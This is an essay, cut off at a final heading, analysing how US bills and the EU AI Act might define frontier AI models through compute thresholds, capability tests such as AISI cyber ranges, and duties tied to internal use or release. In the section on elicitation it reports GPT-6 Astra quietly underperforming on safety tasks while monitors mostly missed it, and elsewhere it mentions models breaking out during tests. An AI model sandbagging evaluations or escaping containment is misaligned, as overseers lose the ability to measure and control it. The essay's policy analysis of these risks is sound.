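A threshold based on training compute does not count the computing power a model uses when it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold might become as powerful as those above it if its user lets it work on a problem for long enough. It reproduces results from the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, in which performance had not leveled off after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. But someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual computing power might be unable to use most of it, because getting past each plateau takes a lot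 of research. The objection is therefore most serious for models already close to the threshold, and Anthropic's figures suggest that there are capable models below it.

### Early notice and outside checks

A developer chooses a model's size and the amount of training data before the main run starts, so it can calculate the run's compute months in advance. Tests of the finished model cannot give a regulator that much warning. Reinforcement learning makes the forecast less certain because a developer may extend it for as long as the model improves, but the developer can still check the running total every day.

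Compute is also a physical resource. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governing AI through compute is feasible partly because compute can be detected and measured and its supply chain is concentrated. Tens of thousands of chips need a building and a power supply, and few companies make the chips.

An inspector can see that a data center exists, but it is much harder to work out how many operations went into one model inside it, and recent outside estimates have been poor. Before Kaplan's post, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 x 10^26 operations, the work of some 50,000 H100 chips. He now thinks that the equivalent of 25,000 chips is more likely, and that the model has about 450 billion active parameters, not the 650 billion he had assumed. Part of his revision concerns number formats. Chips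 process shorter numbers faster, so an outsider who guesses the wrong format gets the wrong total even if the number of chips is right.

Nesov worked from prices, chip specifications and public statements. A regulator with the power to demand training logs could compare them with the data center's own records. The premise holds for an authority that can demand those records, but it is weak for everyone else, including journalists and rival companies who might otherwise notice that a developer had failed to report a model.

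### Small developers and the number of models covered

A training run at the 10^26 threshold costs around $140 million, which is far out of reach for most start-ups and any ordinary university lab but is now a modest sum for the leading companies. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A run at the threshold would cost about 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for things that the compute count for any single model leaves out, such as experiments and serving customers.

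A high threshold does spare small developers, and this premise is the hardest to dispute. Forecasters have worried more that falling hardware costs will bring more and more models over a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gave median projections of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number of new models above each threshold rising every year. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

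The number of models above the higher threshold has grown slowly so far. In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and the Carnegie Endowment expected the other major companies to cross it soon. More than a year later, Anthropic was still training most of its releases below it. To reach the forecast 81 models by the end of 2028, developers would have had to add about two a month from October 2025. They may still catch up, since the forecast puts the fastest growth at the end, but Anthropic's figures make 81 look high.

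The counts themselves are uncertain because analysts build them largely from outside estimates of compute. Any Claude model with an inflated estimate could be counted as above a threshold it hasn't reached. Epoch AI warns that counts for thresholds well below the frontier may instead be too low, because less prominent models are often undocumented and therefore missing from the data.

A fixed compute threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. It covers more models as hardware gets cheaper, but it also misses a growing number of capable models as training methods improve. Raising the threshold would ease the regulator's workload but miss even more of these capable models.

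### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably answer some of this criticism by saying that crossing one should only start an inquiry. A developer would register the model and submit it for testing, and the results would determine what happened next. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that such a rule has little downside, because some companies would do more paperwork than the government intended, but the government would know much more about who is building what. For rules that stop a company from deploying a model, the paper recommends careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until agencies can evaluate risks well themselves.

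This handles harmless models above the threshold but misses dangerous ones below it, because they never trigger the test that would reveal the danger. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence of such a miss, so anyone who defends compute as a filter now has to explain why the threshold should be as high as 10^26.

The consequences of an error also depend on the duties a bill imposes. The three newest proposals include a power to block models, so a harmless model covered by mistake could end up blocked rather than only facing paperwork. This strengthens the case for testing a model before any order to stop.

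### A lower threshold

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would probably bring in many of the Claude models now excluded. By Kumar and Manning's forecast, it would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, from 81 to 165. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million on the assumptions used above, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Covering such companies seems acceptable if they only have to register and run a basic set of tests. Requiring annual audits is more debatable, unless a separate test of company size exempts the smaller firms.

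The relief would be temporary, because with sixfold yearly gains, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of ten in about 15 months. Congress could instead schedule the threshold to fall by a factor of six every year, to keep it at a constant level of capability. Starting from 10^26, the threshold would be about 4.6 x 10^23 after three years, and a run of that size would cost around $650,000, so university labs could cross it. A law based on compute alone therefore cannot keep its threshold at a constant level of capability and also spare small developers for long.

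### A threshold relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the industry, covering every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 models would meet it each year from 2025 to 2028, a number that a small agency could plan for. Small developers would not be covered, and Congress would not have to keep revising a figure in the statute.

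The problem is that the threshold rises with the largest training run. If the largest run to date is 3 x 10^26 operations, Nesov's illustrative figure for Fable 5.0, the threshold is 3 x 10^25, which covers a model trained with 8 x 10^25. If a company trains a model with 1.5 x 10^27 next year, about what Nesov expects for Anthropic's next large run, the threshold rises to 1.5 x 10^26. The older model is then no longer covered, although it is exactly as dangerous as before and better methods have made it cheaper for others to build an equivalent model.

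A relative threshold therefore works well for finding the few most advanced models, where unfamiliar dangers are most likely to appear first, but poorly for tracking a known danger as it spreads to cheaper models. A bill could partly fix this by keeping a model covered once it has qualified, though newly trained models that match it would still not be covered.

A threshold based on the industry's largest training run also makes each developer's status depend on what other developers do. A company couldn't tell whether its own model was covered without knowing the largest compute total, which may be a trade secret. The regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and publish the resulting threshold early enough for companies to plan around it.

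### Adding the compute used for answers

Lowering the threshold or making it relative would not account for models that gain capability by working longer on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers keeping 10^26 for pretraining and adding a smaller threshold for some other systems. The smaller threshold would need a further condition, such as that the model was trained for long chains of reasoning, because otherwise it would replace the larger one. Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, so that condition would exclude few of them.

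Congress could try to directly count the compute a model uses to answer. The same model would then be covered when a laboratory ran it for a week on one problem, but not when a customer asked it for a recipe. A developer cannot know during training how customers will use its model, so it could no longer tell the government in advance whether the law applied.

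## Defining the frontier by what a model can do

A law can also define a frontier model by its abilities, regardless of how much compute went into it. Such a capability threshold needs a stated ability and a test that shows whether a model has it. Without a test, two competent experts could disagree about whether the same model "can materially help a novice make a biological weapon," because "materially" is open to interpretation.

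*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test for this case. Novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. If 10 percent of unaided novices finished the steps and 25 percent of those with the model did, the law would still have to state whether a rise of 15 percentage points is enough.

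Some companies already use capability thresholds in their own safety plans. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these companies name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

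Each of these thresholds concerns one dangerous ability. A law could instead cover any model whose general capability is close to the best available. That test would miss a model built to design viruses if it were useless at everything else, even though the model is a known hazard. It would cover a new general-purpose model that matches the leaders on every common benchmark, even before anyone has found a specific danger in it. The reason to cover such a model is that nobody yet knows what it can do.

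### Four legal designs

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, the Senate bill S.5616, joins compute to capability. A model must meet three conditions:

1. Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.
2. It is either a broadly capable, general-purpose model or one designed to generate material on certain risky subjects, namely biology, chemistry, nuclear technology, radioactive substances and cyber operations.
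3. Users in the United States can access it.

The second condition requires no capability testing, because "designed to" refers to the developer's purpose. A large enough biology model qualifies even if it performs badly, while one trained with 10^25 operations is too small to qualify however well it performs. In practice, the condition covers very large specialist models, which the FRONTIER Act's definition of a foundation model would probably leave out.

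Capability matters more in how S.5616 would update its definition. At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would send Congress any recommended changes, based on the ability of AI models to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Congress would still have to pass those changes. The bill's new office would also evaluate models, but only those that already met the definition, so its tests could not extend the bill's coverage to a dangerous model outside it.

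Test results do change a model's legal status in the model bill that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published in April 2024. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through it clause by clause. It has four tiers:

| Tier | Description | Rule for placing a model | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low concern | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks | At first, under 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
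| Medium concern | A small chance of acquiring such a capability | At first, 10^24 operations or more, unless a higher tier applies | A registered training plan and monthly tests |
| High concern | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Includes any model that scores 80 percent on a listed benchmark | Permits |
| Extremely high concern | Above high concern | Not a fixed score | Further precautions |

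The high tier covers both dangerous abilities and general capability near the frontier. A developer whose medium-concern model reached 80 percent on any listed benchmark would have to stop training and report it.

An exact number like that is easy to enforce, but a benchmark score depends partly on luck. Suppose a listed benchmark has 100 questions and a model would answer 77 percent of all such questions correctly. On a fresh set of 100, it would score 80 percent or more a little over one time in four. After six monthly tests, the chance of at least one such score would be about 85 percent, even if the model had not improved. With 2,500 questions per test, the model would almost never score that high.

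thezvi had other complaints. The registered plan had to include the system's final benchmark scores, which nobody has before training starts. The bill also offered a two-page fast track to image generators, weather forecasters and other narrow tools, and thezvi thought that a system's underlying capabilities should mostly decide who gets one, rather than its intended use.

The European Union's AI Act makes capability the legal criterion and uses compute as evidence of it. The Act puts its heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities," meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that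 its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Because of the presumption, most companies know before training ends whether a model is covered, and technical arguments are needed only in disputed cases. Designation can cover a small, efficient model from a start-up, but only after the Commission or the panel has noticed it.

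The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026 by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the Commerce Department choose which models to cover. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The weakness of a deadline that runs from discovery is that a developer that never tests its model for biological risk would have nothing to report, unless some other rule requires the test.

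### The case for targeting the danger itself

A capability threshold is based directly on what makes a model dangerous, and its meaning stays the same as training takes less compute. If a model that can help a novice make a pathogen is too dangerous in 2026, it will still be too dangerous in 2030, when a developer may need a small fraction of the compute to build one.

Cyber capability is already spreading to cheaper models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. On an older range called The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5,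 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude training, but running costs matter to anyone who would misuse a model. A threshold set at Opus 4.5's level on this range would have covered GLM-5.2 as soon as someone tested it, even if no one knew how much compute its developer had used. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability in the same way.

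Capability tests would also allow a developer's duties to depend on the specific dangers its model poses. A developer whose model is good at hacking could have to run extra security checks, and one whose model is good at virology could have to screen its users. A regulator could not tell these two models apart by their training compute.

### The Zero Energy tests

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range imitates the internal network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The designers of earlier ranges had left a weak route for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra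 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that this one had none.

AISI tested three OpenAI models working without human help or internet access. It had switched off the cyber safeguards that normally make a model refuse to assist with hacking.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | None | 11 of the 11 that finished | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | None | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
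| Median cost in model use | None | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 percent under these conditions would get that result less than one time in twenty.

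The test's conditions limit what its results show. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had automated security controls but no team watching and responding, so the test provides no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection. The network also had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most corporate networks. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials but began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

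Even so, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling," and said they supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol had been rated one level lower, at High.

### Where a legal line would fall

A pass-or-fail rule would have been easy to apply on Zero Energy, because two models succeeded in every completed run and one never succeeded. Any reasonable passing score would have given the same result.

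Other tests of two of the same models show a difference of degree. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on a suite called FrontierCyber. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge at the top level, "Elite." A 50 percent threshold would cover GPT-6 Astra if it were applied to the easy challenges, but not if it were applied to the hard ones. The difficulty labels are also a weak basis for a statute, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

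An easier range would also have set a lower threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed Zero Energy on a pass-or-fail standard, nearly completed The Last Ones, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish that range, in April. If Congress had written The Last Ones into law that month, the threshold would have been at about the level of Mythos Preview. Zero Energy would put it at the level of the Astra models, which came months later and were considerably better at hacking.

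The Zero Energy test is already too easy to separate the two Astra models by success rate, although they still differ in time and cost. AISI had expected the test to stay difficult for much longer. Because tests can become outdated this quickly, there is good reason to name the ability in the statute and leave the test to a regulator who can replace it.

The configuration mistake would also matter more in a legal dispute than in a research report, because a developer facing expensive duties could argue that a network that gives an intruder a head start is not a hardened target. In its next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold. A statute would need that distinction from the beginning, along with a procedure for repeating a faulty test.

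Congress would also have to decide whether testers should switch off a model's safeguards. Switching them off makes more sense when testing whether a law covers a model, because someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and because a developer can sell one model with different protections. For example, OpenAI offers approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests, according to Thesis9. Tests with the safeguards on are more useful later, when a regulator wants to know whether a particular release is safe enough.

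### Finding out whether the law applies

Under a law based purely on capability, a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law covers it. Many developers would test harmless models, and a developer that never tested could say it had no reason to think it was covered. The Center for AI Policy dealt with this by requiring far more developers to test their models than to get permits. A training run of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

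The cost of those tests would vary widely. A run on Zero Energy costs a few hundred dollars, and once a government has built such a range, it can offer it to every developer. A trial with human novices costs far more because testers have to recruit and supervise people. Cheap written tests could therefore come first and show which models need a trial. A dangerous model from a developer below the testing threshold would still go untested, but the threshold can be low if crossing it only means a few inexpensive tests.

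The developer also has difficulty planning, because it can calculate training compute months ahead but cannot test a model that does not exist yet. Forecasts help somewhat. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can predict how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used release dates to predict models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers, then used those ratings to predict scores on software, hacking and AI research tasks.

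The recent record in cybersecurity is discouraging, though. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since exceeded the projections again.

If a company's current model is over a capability threshold, the law could presume that its next, larger model is covered from the first day of training until tests show otherwise. This would give developers more certainty than a forecast of what the new model will be able to do. A company still wouldn't know in advance that its first dangerous model would be covered, so the law would also need to require tests during training and allow a short period to comply.

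### How hard the tester tries

A model's score depends partly on the prompts, tools, time and number of attempts the tester gives it. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model. Apollo Research made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation because the choice changes the expected score so much. AISI's estimate of how fast cyber ability was doubling assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Thesis9, citing AISI's caveats, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

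A legal threshold based on capability tests gives developers a reason to want low scores. Companies now compete to do well on benchmarks, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation could test its model briefly, with poor tools, and truthfully report that the model failed. A model can also cause its abilities to be underestimated by holding back during tests. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

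A regulator could reduce the problem by setting a minimum budget and set of tools, or by running the tests itself. It could also reverse the burden of proof, so that the law covers a model unless the developer shows that it lacks the dangerous ability. OpenAI took this approach voluntarily with an upcoming Astra model, when early results were too strong for the company to rule out the Critical level.

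Reversing the burden of proof works only while there are tests that a safe model would fail and a dangerous one would pass. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a forum essay, argues that such tests are becoming scarce. Companies justify releasing their models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper limit, and they can't do that for a model that passes every available test. The essay suggests using unsolved problems as tests. But if no developer of a leading model could prove the absence of danger, the rule would cover every leading model. That may be acceptable, but the rule would then test for general capability rather than a particular danger.

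### Risks without an agreed test

Cybersecurity is one of the easier risks to test, because testers can see whether a model breaks into a network. Several other risks in the federal debate have no comparable check. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June and found that recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of better ones) and loss of control have no accepted measurement. She thinks that even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies being measured.

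Researchers who design such tests have similar worries. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The funder Open Philanthropy warned in a request for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role governments and companies expected them to play.

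Congress could use tests for some risks before it has tests for all of them. It could start with a cyber threshold and use compute for the other risks until better tests exist, much as the Center for AI Policy initially used compute to classify models. This is workable if the statute also sets a deadline for the missing tests, but deadlines can slip, and a compute rule meant to last two years could easily last ten. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

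### General capability indexes

A law could use a score for overall capability if tests for particular dangers are missing. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, using a method from Ho and colleagues. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic used a version of the index to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, adding internal benchmarks to public ones. The method allows for missing results, so a regulator could score a model tested on only some of the benchmarks.

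An index has an advantage over training compute because a model's score rises with its performance, however the developer achieved it. A threshold set at a fixed score would therefore keep covering models of the same general ability, including many of the efficient Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

However, a model's score is an estimate. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, the model would fall below it on the best estimate, but its true score could plausibly be above it. The statute would have to specify whether to use the best estimate or one end of the range. Using the lower end would favor developers in close cases, while using the upper end would favor coverage.

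A model's score can also change when new results are added, because the method fits all the models and benchmarks together. A company could therefore gain or lose legal duties without changing its product. Congress could avoid this by naming a reference model and covering any model that matches it on the same set of tests. Congress would also have to choose one index, because the same score means different things on Epoch's index and on Anthropic's version, which includes tests that outsiders cannot run.

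A general score is a poor measure of specialist models. A system trained on protein sequences cannot take most of the tests, and one that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else would get a middling score. So an index cannot replace tests for particular dangers, though it could help decide which general-purpose models should take those tests.

Pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed as part of a common limit, would be a worse measure for a statute. It misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Companies also calculate loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the figures themselves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's paper. A developer can change its figure by adjusting how it trains or evaluates the model. Anthropic also worries that a limit on loss would push companies toward more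 reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Anthropic instead proposes that companies track three measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan wrote about limits that companies would set for themselves, and they can use judgment when the measures conflict. A regulator enforcing a statute would need a rule for that case. It would also need an accepted test for each measure, and only overall capability is close to having one.

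## Tying duties to release, use or internal use

Compute and capability tests determine which models a law covers, but the law must also set when duties begin. They can begin when training starts, when the company first uses the model internally, when it releases the model to outsiders, or when the model is used by many people or in a sensitive setting. This choice can determine whether a developer has any duties at all. S.5616, for example, covered only models that users in the United States could access, so it would not have covered a model that its developer kept to itself, however large.

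### What each bill attaches to each moment

| Moment | What would begin there |
|---|---|
| Start of training | FRONTIER Act (July): registration for large developers, and exposure to emergency orders. SAFE AI Act: possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Internal use | GAAIA: a published account of how the developer decides on internal use and manages its risks. FRONTIER Act: an account of those decisions, plus a confidential risk summary every three months. SAFE AI Act: government testing beforehand |
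| Release | GAAIA and FRONTIER Act: a public report on the model. SAFE AI Act: government testing beforehand. MONITOR Act: government approval beforehand |
| Wide or sensitive use | GAAIA and FRONTIER Act: no new duty on deployers, and states may regulate use. SAFE AI Act: developer liability for unintended actions a model takes against third parties |

A company that starts a large enough training run becomes a frontier developer under the July bill. If it is also in the large tier, it may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current registration. Under the House text, the registration lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contact people, but not its models or planned training runs. The Commerce Department would therefore know which large companies were working with frontier models, but would not learn from the registration that a company was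 training a new one.

The SAFE AI Act could do much more at this stage. It would let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues think this oversight power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

GAAIA would require a large developer to explain in its published frontier AI framework how it decides whether to use a model internally and how it manages the catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that the model gets around an oversight mechanism. The June text from the U.S. House directed CAISI to open a confidential channel for reports on internal use, but set no deadline for developers to send them.

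The July bill filled that gap. Large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of internal-use risks at least every three months, unless the department agreed to another schedule. For very large developers, the IVO's assessments would also cover internal use. But the July bill dropped GAAIA's requirement that a framework cover managing internal-use risk and circumvented oversight. This change may only remove duplication, since the quarterly summaries cover much of the same material. However, the summaries are confidential, while the framework is public.

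Neither text defines internal use. The July bill refers to "internally deployed models" even though its definition of "deploy" requires a third party. Suppose a developer lets 50,000 engineers at its parent company use a new model. If the parent is not a third party, this is internal use and no public report is due. It is also unclear whether safety testing counts as internal use. Several of this year's break-outs happened during tests, so a summary that left tests out would omit the events that members of Congress cite most.

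Any frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The July bill excludes access that a developer gives a third party for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model." GAAIA's version did not include the word "primary," which will matter when access serves both development and ordinary use. For example, a company might offer a "research preview" to 200,000 volunteers, who use it for their ordinary work while the company studies their feedback. The company could argue that the main purpose is development, even though the volunteers have the same access a customer would.

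The July bill also lets a developer postpone the public report if it deploys a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons. The Commerce Department must still get the report on time.

The two December bills would do more than require disclosure. MONITOR would require approval before release, and SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Rep. Celeste Maloy, SAFE's Republican sponsor, described a later deadline, by which time a model could already have done a great deal inside a company. In the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy said she wanted companies to show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use."

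**Use.** The House texts contain little about deployers. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that GAAIA left most of them outside its direct scope, and the July bill does the same. A hospital that rents a frontier model for triage but trains no models itself is not a frontier developer.

### Counting users

A law could impose duties only once a product has a large audience. Dean Ball (2025), a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, set out such a test in detail in a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*.

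His measure is monthly active users, the number of distinct people in the United States who start at least one logged-in session or API call with the developer's system in a calendar month. (An API lets one company's software use another's.) A developer meets the threshold if its average over the previous twelve months is at least 25 million. The count combines substantially similar products and includes affiliates under common control.

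A developer over the threshold would have to publish a "model behavior specification" if minors might foreseeably use its products. This document describes how the system should behave, which rules it may never break and whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. An annex covers protections for minors. A developer of a language model designed mainly for children would have to publish the same document regardless of how many users it has.

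The twelve-month average keeps a brief fad from triggering the duty, but it also delays the duty for a product that is popular from launch. Suppose a new app has 60 million US users every month from launch. If the months before launch count as zero, the average reaches 25 million after five months. The developer then has 120 days from the end of the month in which it meets the threshold, so the document is due nine or ten months after launch.

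The test would catch the big consumer chatbots. It would also catch an old and fairly weak model that a popular social app had built in, which makes sense if the worry is children and makes none if the worry is bioweapons. It would miss:

- a model that only its developer's staff use, because a few thousand employees are nowhere near 25 million
- an open-weight model that people run on their own machines, since they never start a session with the developer
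- a model whose users are mostly abroad
- a specialized hacking tool with 300 customers.

Indirect use is harder to count. When a patient uses a hospital's appointment assistant, the hospital's software calls the developer's API, and the developer may not know how many patients use the assistant. Ball's draft would let the Federal Trade Commission write the counting rules.

For catastrophic risk, he used a test based on spending instead. A separate provision requires any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months to publish a safety and security framework, however many users it has. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models. A user count is a reasonable way to find products that shape many people's daily lives, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

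### The case for regulating use

People who want the law to concentrate on use argue that a model causes harm only when someone uses it or puts it in a position to act. The same model can help a teacher write a quiz and help a criminal fake a convincing email from someone's bank, and a rule that applies during training has to treat both purposes alike. A deployer knows much more about how the model will be used. A hospital, for example, knows who its patients are, what records the assistant can open and whether a nurse checks its answers.

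Existing law also covers much of this. A hospital owes its patients reasonable care whether a receptionist or a program books their appointments, and fraud is a crime with or without AI. Ball builds his draft on this point. He writes in its findings that tort law, under which people can sue for harm caused by carelessness, is "better suited than static regulations or licensure" to a technology that changes quickly. What counts as reasonable care can change with the technology, while a licensing rule has to be amended. He also calls prescriptive regulation of development inappropriate while the technology is young.

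His definitions divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. A hospital that fine-tunes a rented model becomes the developer of the fine-tuned version. In a lawsuit, the court should consider who had "material control," meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in the setting where the harm occurred. The original developer could have that control if it runs the model on its own servers, and the hospital could have it if it chose to let the model cancel appointments unsupervised.

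The 2026 bills keep this division of labor. According to the sponsors' summary of GAAIA, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the draft would not preempt common-law remedies or laws on AI use or deployment. The July FRONTIER Act protects state laws on "the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users," almost exactly Ball's wording. The bill's sponsors accept that part of the argument but also place federal duties on developers.

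The argument is convincing for ordinary harms, where an identifiable deployer has money and a reputation to lose. It is weaker for the disasters that frontier bills address. A lawsuit comes after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay the damages from a disaster that kills thousands. Someone who wants to build a weapon will also ignore the rules for deployers. Ball's own draft accounts for this by requiring the biggest spenders to publish, before anything has gone wrong, their criteria for stopping training or deployment.

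### The case for starting before release

In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally." In its letter, which ARI published, the coalition complained that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

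A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model, even if the developer never meant to release it. A duty to protect the weights therefore has to begin as soon as they are worth stealing, which may be partway through training.

The model could also do damage while its developer is still testing it. In this year's break-outs, the outside organizations had not bought or installed anything. A law that starts at release would not cover such an incident if it involved an unreleased model.

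A company may choose not to release its best model because it worries about misuse, or because it might make more money by using the model to speed up its own research than by renting it out. The customers who normally discover a product's faults would then never see it. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, the most important decisions could all be made inside the company, and a government that monitored only product launches would find out about them late.

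These reasons support different duties. The risk of theft justifies requiring security from an early stage, but not government approval of every experiment. The risk that a model will break out justifies containing and monitoring it during tests. Only the possibility that companies will use powerful models internally without ever releasing them is a strong reason to examine models before their developers use them.

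### The cost to research

A natural objection to requiring a government test of each version before staff can use it is that most of what a research lab trains never reaches the public. Researchers try an idea, find that it does not work and delete the result. The company would have to pay for tests of models it never releases, and the researchers best placed to find a model's flaws would have to wait to examine it.

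How much this matters depends on how long the test takes. Suppose a lab produces a new internal version every two weeks. A test as long as the Astra models' median runs on Zero Energy would delay each version by about 5 to 13 percent of those two weeks, or less if the lab could run the test during the last stage of training. A six-week trial with human novices would still be running when the next version replaced the one it was meant to clear.

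The objection is weak against the July FRONTIER Act. The bill's main internal-use duties are to explain how the company makes its decisions and to provide a quarterly summary. Both apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so a university lab would owe neither. The objection is more serious for SAFE, which would require models to be tested before internal deployment. Much would depend on what "deployment" means inside a company. Researchers who question a model on an isolated machine are running an experiment, but a model that can edit the company's code and launch its own training runs is being used for work, and its mistakes can spread.

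A statute could require testing before a developer gives a model access to the internet or to the developer's main code base or training systems. Researchers could still study a new model freely in isolation. A weakness of this rule is that it would rely on companies to be honest about how isolated the model was, and in the past year several test environments turned out to be less isolated than their operators believed.

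### Three cases

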